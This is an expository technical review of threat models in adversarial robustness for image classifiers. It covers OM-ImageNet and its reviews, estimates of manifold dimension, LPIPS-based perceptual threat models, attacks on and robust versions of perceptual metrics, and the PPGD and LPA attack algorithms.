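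Every image in OM-ImageNet has a code, because the images are generated from codes. It is less clear that every code gives a valid image. The dataset is made by projecting photographs, and nothing guarantees that every extended code is the projection of some photograph. During training, the StyleGAN used only style codes that its first part produces, with the same code in every layer or a mixture of a few, while the extended space allows any combination. The manifold information is therefore exact only if the manifold is defined as the whole range of $g$. Lin and colleagues define it this way, which is legitimate for a constructed dataset, but it lets the attacker use images that could not come from projecting any photograph. One StyleGAN also covers all ten classes, so only the small latent budget of 0.02 keeps an attack from changing an image's true class.

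### The reviewers' objections

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper in 2020 together with its anonymous reviews, and several of them dispute the claim of exactness.

One reviewer thought the main weakness was that Lin and colleagues had not clearly defined "manifold". In a footnote in the paper, they use the word for any lower-dimensional representation of images and say that this may not satisfy the mathematical definition. They repeated in their reply that they meant the range of the generator. The reviewer accepted this as a valid definition but did not think it resolved the practical concerns.

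The same reviewer objected that projection loses information, and that images can look realistic without modelling the underlying photographs accurately. Lin and colleagues concede in their supplement that some fine detail disappears. A network trained normally on the projected images labelled 74.72% of projected test images correctly, but only 67.21% of the original photographs. The photographs show the same scenes with the same labels, so the 7.5-point drop comes from the projection error alone. For a network trained against an $L_\infty$ pixel ball, the drop was only 2.2 points, from 73.31% to 71.08%. Much of the difference between a photograph and its projection may therefore be subtle pixel detail that a network learns to ignore during adversarial training.

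The reviewer's more fundamental complaint was that the gap between projected and natural images is artificial. Lin and colleagues treat the original photographs as "out-of-manifold" test images, yet the training and test photographs both come from Mixed-10, which the StyleGAN was supposed to model. After reading the researchers' reply, the reviewer still asked why the data would fall outside an exact manifold of the data. Lin and colleagues had touched on this only when a different reviewer asked why the manifold counted as exact. They explained that their classifier trains on the projected images, for which the manifold information is exact. This answer is consistent, but it supports the complaint, because the manifold is exact for the new dataset of projected images and only approximate for the photographs.

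Another reviewer asked whether the latent attack might partly be an attack on $g$, exploiting strange behaviour in $g$ that the classifier should not have to withstand. The reviewer wondered whether the smoothness of $g$ already prevents this, or whether $g$ should also be trained for robustness. Lin and colleagues did not answer the question in their reply, even though every on-manifold accuracy they report depends on it.

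Reviewers also asked how the method could work on an ordinary dataset. Lin and colleagues proposed training a generator, projecting the data and training on the projections. One reviewer remained unconvinced because nobody had run the fair comparison, which is with ordinary adversarial training on the original photographs. Projecting each test image before classifying it produced better results, but three reviewers gave these little weight because the attacker did not know about the projection. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) had already listed several similar defences, which search for the nearest generated image, and noted that all of them remained vulnerable.

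The reviewer who asked about attacks on $g$ nevertheless considered OM-ImageNet a valid solution, because people recognise the same content in the projected images and the robust classifier also works on natural ones. In its summary of the reviews, the conference doubted that the defence works but welcomed the dataset as a way to test the manifold idea. That assessment seems about right, because OM-ImageNet shows what on-manifold training does when every training image has a code, but not whether anyone could have such information about photographs.

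### How many dimensions do photographs have?

Researchers don't agree on the dimension of the manifold, one of the simplest facts about it, even for handwritten digits. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance. On a $d$-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$. Their estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they counted. To check the method, they applied it to images from a GAN in which only 10 latent numbers could vary, and it gave about 10.

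That check covered a small number of dimensions, where the method works best. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) tried a nearest-neighbour estimator of the same type on synthetic images with exactly 100 dimensions and got between 34 and 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, which learns the direction in which a slightly noisy image becomes more probable. Close to the manifold, this direction points straight back to it. They collect these directions at many noisy copies of one image, count the independent ones, and subtract that number from the total number of pixels. With this method they estimated 98 and 100 dimensions on the synthetic images. On MNIST they estimated 152, compared with 13 to 14 from nearest neighbours, 38 from one linear method and 706 from another.

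Stanczuk and colleagues' figure of 152 is for the digit 9 and is the highest across the ten digits. Their figure for the digit 1 is 66. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a similar diffusion-based method and also finds 66 for the digit 1, but finds 104 for the digit 9.

Dimension estimates for larger images are no more reliable. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 45 dimensions for classes in LSUN, a dataset of scenes such as bedrooms, but this estimate also relies on nearest neighbours and is probably too low. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLIPD, the first estimator fast enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and applied it to natural images whose true dimension is unknown. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) then found that FLIPD gives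 negative dimensions for 512 × 512 images at higher noise levels. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) attributes such results to the very large number of directions that lead off the manifold, which can overwhelm the signal. Its own estimator stays close to the true dimension at almost all noise levels, but that result is for synthetic data whose dimension is known.

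Noise makes the dimension of a manifold hard to estimate and even hard to define. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that all the estimators it tests do worse as noise increases, and that collecting more data does not necessarily help. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) calls the task partly ill-defined, because noise gives the set of possible images as many dimensions as there are pixels. Cameras add some noise to every pixel, so the manifold of real photographs, taken literally, would fill a region of pixel space, and the on-manifold threat model would permit the pixel noise it is supposed to exclude. The threat model makes sense only for idealised, noise-free images, which no dataset contains. Pope and colleagues themselves say that one cannot be sure a dataset lies on or near a manifold at all.

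Even the correct dimension does not determine the manifold. The lines $(z, 0)$ and $(z, -0.2)$ both have dimension 1, but only one of them is the manifold.

### How much data would it take?

Statistical theory gives some idea of how hard it is to locate the manifold itself. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, examine a result that Genovese and colleagues proved in 2012. It concerns the largest distance between the true and the estimated manifold at any point. For smooth manifolds of dimension $d$, even the best method has a worst-case error that shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, as

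$$n^{-2/(2+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the error takes $2^{(2+d)/2}$ times as much data. For $d = 20$ that is 2,048 times as much, and for $d = 43$, the top of the range that Pope and colleagues give for ImageNet, it is about 5.9 million times. The error never reaches zero with a finite sample, so data alone cannot provide exactness in the strict sense.

Real images might be easier than the worst case, but Koulakis and Seibold's experiments are not encouraging. They made image datasets with up to four known factors, such as the position, size and rotation of a simple shape, so they could measure the geometry almost exactly. The error of a VAE fell no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as much data. They tested only one off-the-shelf VAE configuration, so better generators may do better. Their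 method works only up to four or five dimensions, so nobody can yet run the same test on photographs.

### Gaps between the pieces

The manifold may also consist of separate pieces, which many generators cannot reproduce. Koulakis and Seibold model each class in a dataset as a separate piece. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the data only occur with $x_1$ between $-2$ and $-1$ or between 1 and 2. Codes are usually drawn from a normal distribution, so the possible codes form a single connected set, and a continuous function always maps a connected set to a connected set. Even with more data or a larger network, a continuous generator that accepts any code and reaches both pieces must therefore also produce points in the gap, where data never occur.

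Class-specific generators solve the problem of gaps between classes, but there may also be gaps within a class. The pieces may also differ in dimension. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses diffusion models to divide data into parts of different dimension, and the MNIST estimates above vary about twofold between digits. A single code length will then be too short for some images or longer than others need. A normalizing flow avoids missing codes, but its range has as many dimensions as the image.

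### Diffusion models as estimates of the manifold

Diffusion models may stay closer to the manifold than the statistical theory suggests. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (Chandramoorthy and de Clercq, 2025) shows that for a wide class of generators, very small learning errors move the generated images along the manifold and not away from it. The last steps of generation pull images strongly towards the manifold, which cancels errors that point off it but not errors along it. In the paper's MNIST model, a change in the most sensitive direction turned a generated digit into another recognisable digit, while a change of the same size in the 100th most sensitive direction produced visible artefacts.

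This would make generated images outside the true set less common, but the theorem covers only infinitesimal errors and gives only a sufficient condition. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq also present a flow-matching model (a related type of generator) that lacks the property. Diffusion models need more data when the dimension is higher. In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026), models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic images did consistently better on 10-dimensional than on 100-dimensional data, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew.

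The theorem also provides little assurance against an attacker. Learning errors are a by-product of training, but in a latent attack the attacker chooses the code where the generator's remaining errors do the most harm to the classifier. An error that is negligible in almost every generated image can still matter if the attacker can find the exceptions.

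## Which inputs does the neural perceptual threat model allow?

The neural perceptual threat model allows every image whose distance from the original, as measured by a neural network, is within a fixed bound. It doesn't require images to stay on a manifold, so an attacker may add faint noise to the background of a handwritten digit as long as the measured distance stays within the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a computable substitute for the set of all changes that people cannot see.

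### Every change that people cannot see

Write $d^*(x_1, x_2)$ for how different two images look to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the true perceptual distance. People cannot tell two images apart if the distance is at most some threshold $\varepsilon^*$, which may vary from image to image. The perceptual threat model for an image $x$ is the set

$$\{\, \tilde x : d^*(x, \tilde x) \le \varepsilon^* \,\}.$$

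This set includes faint noise, slight warping and slight colour shifts, so the designer of a defence does not have to list the kinds of attack in advance. The true label also stays the same without an extra constraint, because someone who cannot tell the altered image from the original will give both the same label. The on-manifold threat model needs a generator for each class to preserve the label.

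Nobody can compute $d^*$, because measuring it requires asking people. People can say whether two pictures look the same, but they cannot supply the gradient that an attack follows. They are also far too slow. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Laidlaw and colleagues train for 100 passes through the data with ten attack steps per image, so having a person check the distance once per step could require 50 million answers for a single training run.

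The perceptual threat model is narrower than the unrestricted threat model, which Brown and colleagues described in 2018. The unrestricted model allows any image that people and the classifier label differently, however visible the alteration. It therefore includes adversarial patches (conspicuous patterns pasted onto part of a picture), heavy artificial fog, and the GAN images of Song and colleagues, which have no original to resemble. The perceptual model excludes all three. A classifier that withstands every invisible change could still fail against a patch.

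### LPIPS step by step

In place of $d^*$, Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on an empirical finding: pictures that look alike to people tend to produce similar activity inside a network trained to classify photographs. The calculation takes a fixed convolutional classifier $g$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Pass the image through $g$ and record the activations, meaning the outputs, of several layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number belongs to one channel, which responds to a particular visual pattern. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, LPIPS uses the first five layers.
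2. At each position, divide the list by its Euclidean length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. Divide everything in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the width and height of the grid.
4. Join the results from all the layers into one long vector, $\phi(x)$.
5. Do the same for the second image and take the $L_2$ distance between the two vectors.

With $\hat g_l$ for the normalised activations of layer $l$, this gives

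$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2.$$

Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations $(3, 4)$ at some position. Their length is 5, so normalising them gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the altered image produces $(6, 8)$ there, the normalised activations are the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. LPIPS compares the pattern of activity across channels and ignores its overall strength. If the altered image produces $(4, 3)$ instead, the normalised activations differ by $(0.2, -0.2)$, which has a length of about 0.28.

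The third step keeps large layers from dominating. If every position changes from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$, the layer contributes 0.28 whether its grid has a hundred positions or ten thousand. If only one position in a hundred changes, the contribution drops to 0.028. A conspicuous change in a small area can therefore contribute little in the early layers. In deeper layers each position responds to a larger part of the picture, so the same change affects a larger share of the positions. Whether the formula allows a patch depends on the patch's size and on the bound.

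The original version of LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements and leaves the distance squared. Laidlaw and colleagues take the square root and drop the weights, because Zhang and colleagues had found that LPIPS works well without them. An LPIPS value of 0.5 in one paper may therefore not be equivalent to 0.5 in another.

### Which network measures the distance?

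For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with label $y$, a neural perceptual adversarial example is an image $\tilde x$ with

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, \tilde x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The network $g$ used to compute the distance can be the classifier under attack or a different one. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded in the first case and externally bounded in the second. The choice of network changes which images the threat model allows, even at the same $\varepsilon$. On ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class, distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from a ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use a limit of 0.25 for self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for externally bounded ones.

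A self-bounded threat model measures distance by the classifier's own activations, so it may exclude an image because the classifier is so sensitive to it. When invisible noise changes a fragile classifier's prediction, it has usually changed the activations a great deal, which makes the self-bounded distance large. Results for one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier are consistent with this. Its accuracy never fell below 39.6% under self-bounded attacks, but an attack bounded by AlexNet reduced it to 2.4%. The two limits match only roughly, so some of the gap may come from one limit allowing larger changes than the other.

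Self-bounded distances also differ between classifiers, so they cannot serve as a common standard. Laidlaw and colleagues always use AlexNet for evaluation, but they do use self-bounded distances in training, where the threat model changes as the classifier learns.

### Do people notice the permitted changes?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their substitute with online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and had to say whether the images were the same or different. One was an ImageNet-100 photograph and the other an adversarial version of it. The study covered five existing attacks and two new ones that search the neural perceptual threat model, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA). All seven attacks were tested at a small, a medium and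 a large bound.

The paper reports about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs. It also mentions roughly 1,000 annotations for each attack and bound, which would make 21,000, the figure in Laidlaw and colleagues' slides. Workers also saw some identical pairs and called 4.1% of them different, which gives a baseline for mistaken answers. The table shows how often they called the adversarial pairs different.

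| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $L_2$ | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For each attack and bound, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when they computed the distance with AlexNet, higher than for any other network they tried. Even a network with random weights gave a higher correlation than the $L_2$ distance.

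That is good evidence that LPIPS tracks visibility on average. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images correctly. The slides also give a correlation of 0.88 for plain $L_2$ distance, so LPIPS is only modestly better. The stronger argument for LPIPS is that it assigns similar distances to different kinds of attack that people notice about equally often, so one LPIPS bound, unlike a pixel ball, can cover them all.

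Some of the permitted changes are visible. At the medium bound, an LPIPS distance of 0.5, workers called 27% of the pairs from LPA different, well above the 4.1% baseline, but only 9% of the pairs from PPGD. Both attacks search the same set, and LPA, which fools classifiers more often, also produces changes that people notice more often. The bound therefore does not fix how visible a change is, and a better search can be expected to find more images whose visible changes LPIPS underestimates. Pixel balls have a milder version of this problem, since workers noticed 11% of the $L_\infty$ changes at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget.

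LPIPS had earlier passed a broader test on BAPPS, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built for it. BAPPS holds about 484,000 human judgements, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). For most of these, people saw a reference patch and two distorted versions and had to pick the version closer to the reference. People often disagree, so their average score for predicting one another's choices is only 73.9%. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports scores of 68.65% and 70.07% for two versions of LPIPS and about 63% for $L_2$ distance.

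Newer distances match human judgments more closely than LPIPS does. *JLD* (2026) compares several distances on 387,603 forced choices between distorted photographs, keeping only pairs with a statistically significant human preference. Its own distance matches that preference 93.3% of the time. LPIPS with the VGG network matches it 82.9% of the time, only slightly more often than PSNR (81.2%), a measure based on squared pixel error. The neural perceptual threat model could use any distance computed by a network in place of LPIPS.

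### Can the distance itself be fooled?

None of these comparisons use images designed to make the distance wrong. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. Kettunen and colleagues demonstrated this a year before the neural perceptual threat model appeared, finding some distances that were too large and others that were too small.

Their first attack looked for images that are close in LPIPS distance but look different to people. They added slight noise to a photograph and used the LPIPS distance between the original and noisy versions as a limit. Within that limit, they moved the photograph as far as possible towards an unrelated picture. Across 30 photographs, the results were about 16 times as far from the original in $L_2$ distance as the noisy version was, and they looked very different from the original.

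The second attack made the LPIPS distance from the original picture as large as possible while keeping the $L_2$ change small. The altered pictures looked much like the originals, but their LPIPS distance, computed with the VGG network, averaged 3.12 times the mean distance between different pictures in the dataset.

Both attacks succeed because LPIPS is much more sensitive to some changes than to others. For a small change $v$ to an image, the squared distance is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v$, where the matrix $H$ describes how strongly LPIPS responds in each direction. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that the strongest response is about 112 million times the weakest. Because the formula is quadratic in $v$, a change in the least sensitive direction must be about $\sqrt{112{,}000{,}000} \approx 10{,}600$ times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to produce the same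 distance. The set of images within a small LPIPS distance is therefore shaped like an extremely stretched ellipsoid.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured the problem for a range of distances. They selected 12,227 BAPPS examples in which everyone had chosen the same distorted image, then altered whichever image the metric had rated as closer until its ranking flipped. A PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to about 4 levels out of 255 flipped 78% of the correct rankings for AlexNet-based LPIPS, 88% for the VGG version and 24% for plain $L_2$ distance. Before the attack, the AlexNet-based LPIPS rankings matched people's choices on 11,303 examples, and the $L_2$ rankings did on 9,750. The attack left 2,497 of those LPIPS rankings correct, compared with 7,402 for $L_2$.

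Changing a single pixel flipped 82% of the correct rankings of AlexNet-based LPIPS. The patches measured only 64 × 64 pixels, so one pixel matters more than it would in a full photograph. Ghildyal and Liu relied on pixel error and their own inspection to judge that the changes were invisible, without a separate human study.

An attacker does not need access to the metric. Ghildyal and Liu distorted images with StAdv to fool AlexNet-based LPIPS, added 20 steps of PGD, and tested the resulting images on other metrics. The images flipped 43% of the correct rankings made by VGG-based LPIPS and 12% of those made by $L_2$. Networks with different architectures evidently share some weaknesses.

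Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, altered images to increase their LPIPS distance from the originals. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, they pushed nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image beyond a distance of 0.5, which they treat as the point where people notice a difference. They took that threshold from Laidlaw and colleagues but define LPIPS in its weighted, squared form, so the threshold may not apply. They also call the budget nearly imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 13 levels, and workers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of the $L_\infty$ changes at 8 levels. The attack clearly increases LPIPS, but some of the changes were probably visible.

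Papers have become more careful about interpreting the LPIPS values they report. *RAID* (2025) measures average LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for $L_\infty$ attacks of 8, 16 and 32 levels, and does not call even the weakest attack imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* treats a lower LPIPS value only as lower measured distortion. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because any one of them can disagree with the others or be attacked itself.

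### Distances that are harder to fool

To fix this, Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, brightness changes and other transformations of both images, so an attacker has to fool the network on all these versions at once. Their first attack now moved images only about 3 times as far as the slight noise did, down from 16 times. Agreement with people on BAPPS hardly changed, at 69.16%. Ghildyal and Liu's transferred images still flipped 33% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings.

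R-LPIPS uses adversarial training instead. Ghazanfari and colleagues left AlexNet unchanged and retrained only the channel weights, on distorted images with worst-case noise added. On one group of BAPPS distortions, an $L_\infty$ attack of 8 levels lowered the score of ordinary LPIPS from 83.52% to about 69% and that of R-LPIPS from 83.04% to about 75%. This modest gain did not hold up well in later tests with a different attack and dataset.

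Those tests also covered DreamSim, a 2023 distance that compares images using the combined outputs of three large networks. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a forced-choice dataset of synthetic images that differ in attributes such as pose, colour and object shape. DreamSim agrees with people on about 96% of NIGHTS examples. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) found that an $L_2$ change of 0.5 to the reference image reduces that agreement to 46.27%, and a change of 2 reduces it to 0.93%.

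LipSim itself comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can never change by more than its input does. For any change $\delta$ to the first image, the distance then satisfies

$$|d(x_1 + \delta, x_2) - d(x_1, x_2)| \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2.$$

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained this network to imitate DreamSim and then tuned it on NIGHTS. The version with the strongest guarantees matches human judgments on 82.89% of examples. Its output is provably stable on 66.39% of examples under any $L_2$ change up to 36/255, and on 23.46% up to 108/255. Both budgets are tiny, since even the larger one, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of the usual size, changes each pixel value by less than a third of an intensity level.

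The guarantee also prevents only one kind of error. An attacker cannot make two nearly identical images seem far apart, but very different images can still have a small distance between them. For example, a distance that is zero for every pair of images would satisfy the inequality.

The most robust distances in this comparison come from adapting CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder adversarially and measured the distance between two images by how far apart the encoder places them. This raised agreement with people on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 92.3% before any tuning on human judgements, an unusual gain for adversarial training. The table gives their results with and without an $L_\infty$ attack of 4/255 on the reference image.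 The LipSim row shows LipSim's most robust version, and the CLIP row includes tuning on NIGHTS.

| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The BAPPS columns matter more for the neural perceptual threat model, because BAPPS tests noise, blur and similar distortions, while NIGHTS tests broader likeness. Under attack, even robust CLIP drops to 29.2% on BAPPS, where guessing would achieve 50%. In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) report progress on a related task, rating how badly a picture has been degraded. Under attacks not used in training, the rank correlation with human ratings rises from between 0.30 and 0.57 to between 0.60 and 0.84. They consider certified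 methods still too slow for real-time use. Speed also matters when training a classifier against a perceptual distance, because that distance must be evaluated millions of times.

### What a blind spot does to the threat model

If the metric assigns too small a distance to a visible change, the threat model allows images that it should exclude. In the worst case, the change also alters the true label, and a correct answer from the classifier is counted as an error. Poor class-specific generators cause the same problem in the on-manifold threat model. An attack is likely to find such images because it searches for any image within the bound that fools the classifier, and LPA's more visible perturbations are consistent with this. Training on these images could teach the classifier to ignore differences that matter.

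If LPIPS assigns too large a distance to an invisible change, the threat model excludes images it was meant to cover. This error is harder to notice because no attack that respects the bound can reach those images, so a classifier could pass every test under the neural perceptual threat model and still fail on them. A real attacker has to get past human eyes, not AlexNet, and can use an invisible change that fools the classifier while greatly increasing the LPIPS distance.

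Laidlaw and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that nearly all the test images on which $L_2$ or StAdv attacks succeeded were also vulnerable to LPA. This shows only that the attacks succeed on the same photographs, not that the altered images from $L_2$ and StAdv lie within the LPIPS bound. Those attacks were also not designed to inflate LPIPS, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker who tries to do so.

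Replacing LPIPS with a more robust distance changes the threat model, so the bound needs a new calibration. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, using R-LPIPS for the bound but keeping its value at 0.5. One classifier's accuracy under LPA fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. They present this as a stronger attack, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same altered images, so a bound of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. The changes in their examples are hard to see, but only another study with human viewers could establish which R-LPIPS bound allows changes as visible as those within an LPIPS bound of 0.5.

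## Why must attacks under a neural perceptual distance be relaxed?

PGD is cheap inside a pixel ball because both of its operations, the step and the projection, have simple formulas. Under the neural perceptual threat model, the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{\tilde x} \; L(f(\tilde x), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of normalised activations that LPIPS compares. The constraint now contains a neural network, so neither operation has a cheap formula. Researchers therefore solve an easier problem in its place. Their choice affects how robust a classifier appears in a test, and also what a classifier learns in training.

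### The shape of the allowed set

A pixel ball is convex, meaning the straight line between any two permitted images stays inside it, so every point outside has exactly one nearest point inside. A set defined by a neural distance need not be convex.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both black, so that $x = (0, 0)$, and $\phi$ consists of a single feature, the smaller of the two pixel values. A network can compute this with one ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because $\min(a, b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the images $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both permitted, since the smaller value is still 0. Their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ is at distance 0.5 and is not permitted. The nearest permitted points to the midpoint are $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.5)$, which are equally close, so an attack cannot project it to a unique point.

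*NCVX* (2022) presents a general solver for constrained machine learning problems and uses the neural perceptual attack as one of its demonstrations. It notes that ReLU networks appear in both the loss and the constraint of this attack, making both non-convex and non-smooth. Attacks on pixel balls have the same difficulty with the loss, but each of their steps ends on a permitted image.

### Perceptual PGD

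PPGD, one of the two perceptual attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues, uses approximate versions of PGD's two operations. Its loss is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so a positive loss means the attack has succeeded.

To find a good step, PPGD treats the loss and the features as linear near the current image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. $J$ now stands for the Jacobian of $\phi$, the matrix that records how each feature responds to each pixel value. A small pixel change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g^\top \delta$ and moves the features by about $J\delta$. For a step of perceptual length $\eta$, the attack therefore looks for

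$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert J\delta \rVert_2 \le \eta.$$

At the best step, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, which gives $J^\top J \delta = \lambda g$ for some number $\lambda$. Solving for $\delta$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the step has the right length gives

$$\delta^* = \eta \, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\lVert J (J^\top J)^{-1} g \rVert_2}.$$

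For a two-pixel image with $J = \text{diag}(10, 1)$, $g = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 1$, the loss is equally sensitive to both pixels, but the perceptual distance is ten times as sensitive to the first.

1. $J^\top J$ is $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, so $(J^\top J)^{-1} g = (0.01, 1)$.
2. Multiplying by $J$ gives $(0.1, 1)$, which has length 1.005.
3. Dividing $(0.01, 1)$ by 1.005 gives the best step, about $(0.010, 0.995)$. It raises the loss by 1.005.
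4. A plain gradient step goes along $(1, 1)$. To have perceptual length 1, it must shrink to about $(0.0995, 0.0995)$, and it raises the loss by only 0.199.

The best step therefore gains five times as much as the plain step for the same perceptual distance, because it puts nearly all of the change where LPIPS is barely sensitive. This advantage grows with the imbalance between the two sensitivities. If they differed by a factor of 10,600, as Kettunen and colleagues estimated for LPIPS, the best step would gain about 5,300 times as much as the plain one.

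Using the formula directly takes too much computation, because for an ImageNet picture $J^\top J$ is a 150,528 × 150,528 matrix with about 23 billion entries. PPGD instead solves $J^\top J \delta = g$ approximately by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of $J^\top J$ with one vector at a time. To multiply a vector $v$ by $J$, PPGD moves the image a tiny distance along $v$ and measures how much the features change. It then multiplies the result by $J^\top$ using backpropagation.

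Starting from zero, one iteration of conjugate gradient gives only the plain gradient direction. Two iterations solve the two-pixel example exactly, but a full-sized photograph could need as many iterations as it has pixel values. Laidlaw and colleagues use five, so PPGD's step lies between the plain gradient and the best step. The algorithm doesn't check how close its step is to the best one.

### Getting back inside the bound

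After a step that overshoots the bound, PPGD has to project. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate methods.

Bisection searches only the straight line from the original image to the altered one. It halves the interval ten times to find the point where the distance equals $\varepsilon$. For an $L_2$ ball, this is also the permitted point nearest to the altered image, but under a neural distance, a permitted point off the line may be much nearer.

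Newton's method follows the gradient of the distance $d$ instead, repeating

$$\tilde x \;\leftarrow\; \tilde x - \big(d(\tilde x, x) - \varepsilon + s\big)\, \frac{\nabla d}{\lVert \nabla d \rVert_2^2}$$

until the image is within the bound, usually after two or three rounds. The small constant $s = 0.01$ makes each round aim slightly inside the boundary, which helps the method finish.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack has changed the pixels by $(0.2, 1)$, a perceptual distance of about 2.24, and the bound is 1. Bisection shrinks both changes by the same factor, to about $(0.089, 0.447)$, and the gain in loss drops from 1.2 to 0.54. Newton's method mostly reverses the change to the sensitive pixel. It takes three rounds and ends at about $(0.016, 0.983)$, with a gain of 1.00.

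### The Lagrangian attack

LPA, Laidlaw and colleagues' other attack, replaces the constraint with a penalty and maximises

$$L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde x, x) - \varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows in proportion to the overshoot outside it. Whether the attack stays within the bound depends on the penalty's weight $\lambda$. In the two-pixel example, each unit of perceptual distance can raise the loss by at most 1.005. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, 0.1 or even 1, the penalised objective keeps increasing as the attack moves further outside the bound. If $\lambda$ is 10, the penalty grows faster than the loss, so the penalised problem has the same best point as the original one.

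Nobody knows the right weight for a real image in advance, so LPA searches for it:

1. Add slight random noise to the original image and set $\lambda$ to 0.01.
2. Take a fixed number of steps along the gradient of the penalised loss. Each step has a chosen perceptual length, which starts at $\varepsilon$ and shrinks to a tenth of that.
3. If the image is now outside the bound, multiply $\lambda$ by ten.
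4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been five rounds, so that $\lambda$ can rise as far as 100.
5. If the image is still outside, project it.

LPA uses the plain gradient and never solves for the best perceptual step. In the two-pixel example, it can still move towards the best point by zigzagging along the boundary. Just outside the bound, the gradient of the penalty points almost entirely along the sensitive pixel, so the next step reverses the change to that pixel and barely affects the other.

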